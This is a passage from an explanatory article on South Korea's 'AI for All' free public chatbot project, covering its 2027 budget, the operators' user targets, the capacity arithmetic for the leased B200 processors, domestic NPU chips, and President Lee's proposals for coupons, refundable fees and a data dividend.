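The operators can spend their 10 billion won on running and stabilising their systems and on working with partner companies. The money for agents is meant to help outside developers offer their agents through all three services, though Kim said some of it might go directly to the operators' platforms (안).

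On these figures, a B200 costs about 85 million won a year to lease, or 9,700 won an hour. At that price, leasing this year's 512 for a full year would cost about 43.5 billion won.

The 250 billion won is part of the citizens' participatory budget, a small share of state spending for projects that members of the public propose or help to choose. 손 (2026), in *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억*, reported that this budget would grow from 13.7 billion won in 2026 to a record 301 billion in 2027. AI for All accounts for 83 percent of the new total, and the other 20 projects would share the remaining 51 billion won.

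서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* puts the ministry's proposed AI budget at 9.4 trillion won, so AI for All would get less than 3 percent of it. The ministry wants to spend 3.85 trillion won, about 15 times AI for All's share, on 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation processors for developing more advanced models.

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. Lawmakers had cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion elsewhere, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). The 250 billion won is therefore best read as a proposed figure, since the final one could differ.

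### Five million each

Each operator is aiming for about 5 million monthly users. Some headlines give the project's target for the end of the year as 5 million users and others as 15 million, but both figures come from the same briefing on 4 September. Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026) added the three operators' targets together for its headline.

Someone who tries all three services in December will count three times toward the 15 million total, so in principle the same 5 million people could meet every target. The number of people who use at least one service would be a better measure of reach, but the operators would have to compare their user lists to work it out, which would raise privacy problems.

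| Operator | End of 2026 | Later goal |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 5 million | 10 million by October 2027 |
| KT | About 5 million | No user target given; systems for up to 20 million in 2027 |
| Kakao | 5 million | 10 million by February 2027, 30 million by 2030 |

Kakao wants to grow the fastest, doubling its users within about two months of reaching the first target. KT's Lee Jin-hyung said his company did not plan to pursue users too aggressively.

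### How far 512 processors go

The simplest way to judge the supply is to divide the users by the processors.

| Monthly users | Processors | Monthly users per processor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million in total | 512 | 9,800 |
| 15 million in total | 512 | 29,300 |
| 5 million at an operator with the larger share | 256 | 19,500 |
| 5 million at an operator with a smaller share | 128 | 39,100 |

Each operator's target is 5 million, so the first row applies only if they fall far short of it. But even 39,100 people per processor may be manageable, because very few of them will want an answer at the same moment.

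A processor works on many replies at once, adding a token to each at every step. Each conversation takes up memory, and as the number of replies grows, each one appears more slowly. The operators therefore need to know how many replies will be in progress at the busiest time, which depends on when people ask and how long the answers are.

Suppose that 15 million monthly users each ask one question a day, that a tenth of the questions arrive in the busiest hour, and that a reply has 500 tokens and appears at 25 tokens a second. In that hour, about 417 questions would arrive every second, and each would take 20 seconds to answer. The table compares this with two other cases. In one, each request takes ten times as many tokens, as it easily could if an agent had to search, make comparisons and fill in a form. In the other, 5 million users all try the service on the same evening and ask three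 questions each within three hours.

| Case | Replies in progress at once | Per processor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million users, short answers | 8,300 | 16 |
| 15 million users, tasks of 5,000 tokens | 83,000 | 163 |
| 5 million users on one busy evening, short answers | 27,800 | 54 |

These assumptions are invented, but the comparison holds for any similar ones. A third as many users can need more than three times the computing power if they all arrive together, and a change from short answers to long tasks matters more than the number of users or when they arrive. The launch is likely to resemble the busy evening, with heavy publicity and a chatbot that mostly gives short answers. Agents will push the operators towards longer tasks in 2027.

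When the ministry presented the budget on 1 September, Gong Jin-ho, who heads its AI policy planning division, said that 2,000 B200s could serve about 10 million daily users and that the money was sufficient. That is 5,000 daily users per processor. At that rate, this year's 512 processors could serve 2.56 million people a day, or 17 percent of 15 million monthly users. An operator with 128 processors could serve 640,000 a day, about 13 percent of its target.

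That 13 percent is plenty if most people use the services only once or twice in December, but if they start to use the chatbot as they use a search engine, it is far too little and the operators would run short of processors.

Gong did not explain how many questions he expected each person to ask, or how long the answers would be, so his figure of 10 million could be too high or too low. Kim Kyung-man said a few days later that 2,000 B200s comfortably exceeded what Korean chatbot services currently need. That is less reassuring about agents, which use many more tokens and which the ministry considers the more important part of the project.

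An operator that promises unlimited use can still run short of processors. It can then make people wait, shorten its answers or send more questions to a small model, all without imposing a quota. Users would notice a queue more easily than a weaker model, so the operators will be tempted to use the weaker model.

### Korean chips

The operators can also add their own processors, and the government hopes that many of these will be Korean. KT plans to run its Mi:dm model on Korean AI chips (NPUs). It is also considering splitting a single request between a GPU and an NPU, with one chip processing the question and the other generating the reply. These stages have different hardware requirements because a model can process the whole question in parallel but generates the reply one token at a time.

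Lee Jin-hyung said that KT had tested Rebellions' chips with Korean models and been impressed by their performance. He expected NPUs to gradually take on a larger share of the work, especially to reduce running costs. Baek Jun-ho, the chief executive of FuriosaAI, wants Korean NPUs to produce much of the text that AI for All generates. Both chipmakers would gain from that outcome, since Rebellions belongs to KT's consortium and FuriosaAI to Kakao's.

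Kim Kyung-man argued that wide use of AI for All could create a substantial market for such chips, which the ministry supports from a separate budget. For now, the ministry is spending about two-thirds of the AI for All money on leasing American processors. Officials justify the project partly by the risk of depending on foreign AI, but it will depend on Nvidia for at least its first year.

### Paying for it after the subsidy

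AI companies and commentators have doubted from the start that the services can pay for themselves. An industry source quoted by 윤 (2026), in *무료 AI에서 돈 버는 AI로…'모두의 AI' 사업성 시험대['모두의 AI' 기대와 현실⑤]*, said that attracting more free users and making a profit were separate matters, and that the companies needed a way to move people to specialised services.

The ministry has replied that companies can earn money from more advanced functions, as long as the basic ones stay free and the project's public purpose does not suffer.

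Its own figures give a rough idea of how hard that will be. Leasing 2,000 processors for 170 billion won to serve 10 million people a day costs 17,000 won a year per daily user, or about 1,400 won a month. At that rate, an operator with 10 million monthly users, 3 million of whom use the service on a typical day, would need about 51 billion won a year for processors alone. If it sold an advanced version at a hypothetical price of 5,000 won a month, it would need 850,000 subscribers, or 8.5 percent of its monthly users, to cover that cost.

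According to the bidding documents, 1.8 million of the 23 million regular users of generative AI pay for it, or just under 8 percent. The operator would therefore have to persuade a slightly larger share of its users to pay than all AI companies in Korea together have managed, while offering a good chatbot for free. Its actual costs would also be higher, because it has to pay staff and model suppliers and because subscribers tend to use a service more. On the other hand, processors may become cheaper to lease, and better software can get more work out of each one. KT's plan to save tokens by choosing suitable models would help, but a 20 percent saving would still leave more than 40 billion won to cover.

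Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI company 42Maru, thinks the first stage has to be free and that each operator must then find its own business model. He pointed out to 김 that early search engines also lacked one until search advertising appeared. This is a fair precedent, though an AI reply generally costs more to produce than a page of search results, and advertising would fit badly with advice on medicines or public benefits.

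The government will pay for the processors in 2027. It has not said how much it will pay in each year after that, or what an operator may do if support ends before the service makes money.

### The cabinet meeting of 1 December

Bae presented his plans for AI for All to President Lee Jae-myung at a cabinet meeting two weeks before the launch. He said the project's first advantage was free access to something close to a paid service, but Lee disagreed.

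*李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026) reports that Lee said a free service was not very desirable and asked for a way to charge people without burdening them. He argued that people undervalue what they get for free, and that they should pay something, even if they get it back, so that they recognise the service has value. He also wanted the companies to compete, because he said an operator that receives a fixed sum every year has no reason to work hard.

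Lee suggested several ways of doing this:

- The state could give people coupons to spend on the AI service they prefer, and the operators would earn more as more people chose them.
- People could pay a fee and get the money back in local currency, the vouchers that Korean local governments issue for use in neighbourhood shops.
- A "data dividend" could reward people whose use of Korean AI produces data that improves it.
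- People who study with AI for All could earn points and convert them into local currency.

김 reported that Bae suggested people who shared data from their activity on the services might earn mileage points. This resembles the credit towards AI use that he proposed in July, and it would keep the service free.

Lee had raised similar ideas before in other contexts. In an interview published on 10 June, he said that Korea needed a new mechanism, like a basic income, to return part of the excess profits from AI to the public, Financial News reported. On 30 June he told officials to look into converting unused card and shopping points into local currency, according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2026). His remarks in December therefore look more like an attempt to fit AI for All into policies he already favoured than a sudden change of mind. But they came very late, after the operators had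 spent more than three months preparing to offer the service for free.

Lee's argument that people undervalue free things is not very convincing here. KakaoTalk is free, and almost the whole country relies on it. If AI for All charged even a small fee, the millions of Koreans on free plans would compare a paid Korean service with a free American one they already know. Lee seemed to recognise this, since he also said that people who are used to foreign AI would need an extra benefit to choose a Korean service.

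### What coupons would change

Lee's point about incentives is stronger. If an operator received a fixed 10 billion won a year and had to lease its own processors, each additional daily user would cost it about 1,400 won a month, on the ministry's figures, and bring in no revenue. The operator would then have a financial reason to keep the service just good enough to satisfy the ministry and to prefer fewer users.

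If every user had a coupon worth 2,000 won a month, the same person would bring the operator 600 won more than the processors cost. The operator would lose the whole 2,000 won if a rival won that user over, so it would have a reason to make its answers more accurate, fix faults quickly and advertise.

The ministry's plan for 2027 falls between the two. Only 30 billion of the 250 billion won, or 12 percent, goes to the operators in equal payments. Kim Kyung-man expects to see by around March which services people use most, and the ministry will probably give those operators more processors. A popular operator could then serve its users, but it would not profit from them as it would under a coupon scheme. Lee's criticism of fixed support therefore applies to only a small part of the plan.

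Coupons could also give operators bad incentives. If each person's coupon has a fixed value, the most profitable users are those who redeem it and then ask very little, so an operator might spend more on sign-up gifts than on better answers. If coupons pay by the token instead, operators gain from long-winded replies. The ministry's plan to share out processors by use could have the same fault if it counts tokens, because an operator that used fewer tokens to answer the same questions would get fewer processors. Counting the people who return each month, or the tasks they complete, would be fairer.

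Cost is a more immediate obstacle. A coupon of 2,000 won a month for 15 million people would cost 360 billion won a year, well over the 250 billion won proposed for all of AI for All. That budget would cover only about 1,400 won a month per person, and would leave nothing for direct support or new agents.

A coupon scheme would probably favour Kakao, which can show a button for redeeming the coupon to nearly everyone in the country. The government could limit this advantage by letting people spend coupons on any service that met the rules on Korean models. Naver, ESTsoft or a start-up could then compete for users without having won the tender. That would test Lee's idea better than a contest among the three companies the ministry has chosen.

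Coupons would also be a change of policy. In September, Financial News quoted Bae as saying that the project would never encourage the consortia to compete, and that they should cooperate under a single brand. Coupons would still allow some cooperation, since the operators could share safety tests and connections to government systems while competing for users. But the government would have to decide whether it wants competition or cooperation more.

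### Refunds and the data dividend

A fee that the state refunds is an indirect subsidy to the operators. If 15 million people each paid 5,000 won a month and got it all back, the operators would receive 900 billion won a year and the state would have to pay out the same amount in refunds. Users would have to pay first and claim the money later, and some would give up. Older people and those on low incomes, whom the project is supposed to help most, are the most likely to be put off.

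최 expects the discussion to include refunds worth more than the fee. These would certainly attract subscribers, but many might sign up just to collect the difference and never ask a question. A coupon could support the operators in the same way without requiring people to pay upfront.

The data dividend rests on the idea that a service improves as more people use it, so users deserve a share of the benefit. A record of where the AI misunderstood an ordinary question about a Korean pension does help a developer and is hard to obtain elsewhere, but most conversations are worth very little individually. If the government set aside a tenth of the 250 billion won for 15 million users, each would receive less than 1,700 won a year.

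Larger payments would encourage abuse. If payments rose with use, people could use programs to submit questions all night, which would waste computing power and fill the training data with useless questions. Rewarding frequent users, as Lee suggested, would also send most of the money to people already comfortable with AI, although the project is partly meant to help those who are not.

Payment complicates consent as well. A person who shares conversations about debts or an illness for a few thousand won may badly need the money, and may not realise how much the conversations reveal. The government could reduce this risk by excluding sensitive subjects and paying participants a small flat sum regardless of how much they type. Awarding points for completing a course would be easier, because an operator can check whether someone has finished it.

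### What people will pay on 15 December

None of these proposals appears to have led to a decision by 6 December. On the evening of the cabinet meeting, Edaily still reported that the service would launch on the 15th as a free service, and that vouchers and data dividends were only under review. Lee had asked officials to examine his ideas, not ordered the operators to introduce a fee.

People can therefore expect the basic chatbot to be free on 15 December, with no coupon or dividend for using it. None of the operators appears to have published prices for the extra functions they may charge for.
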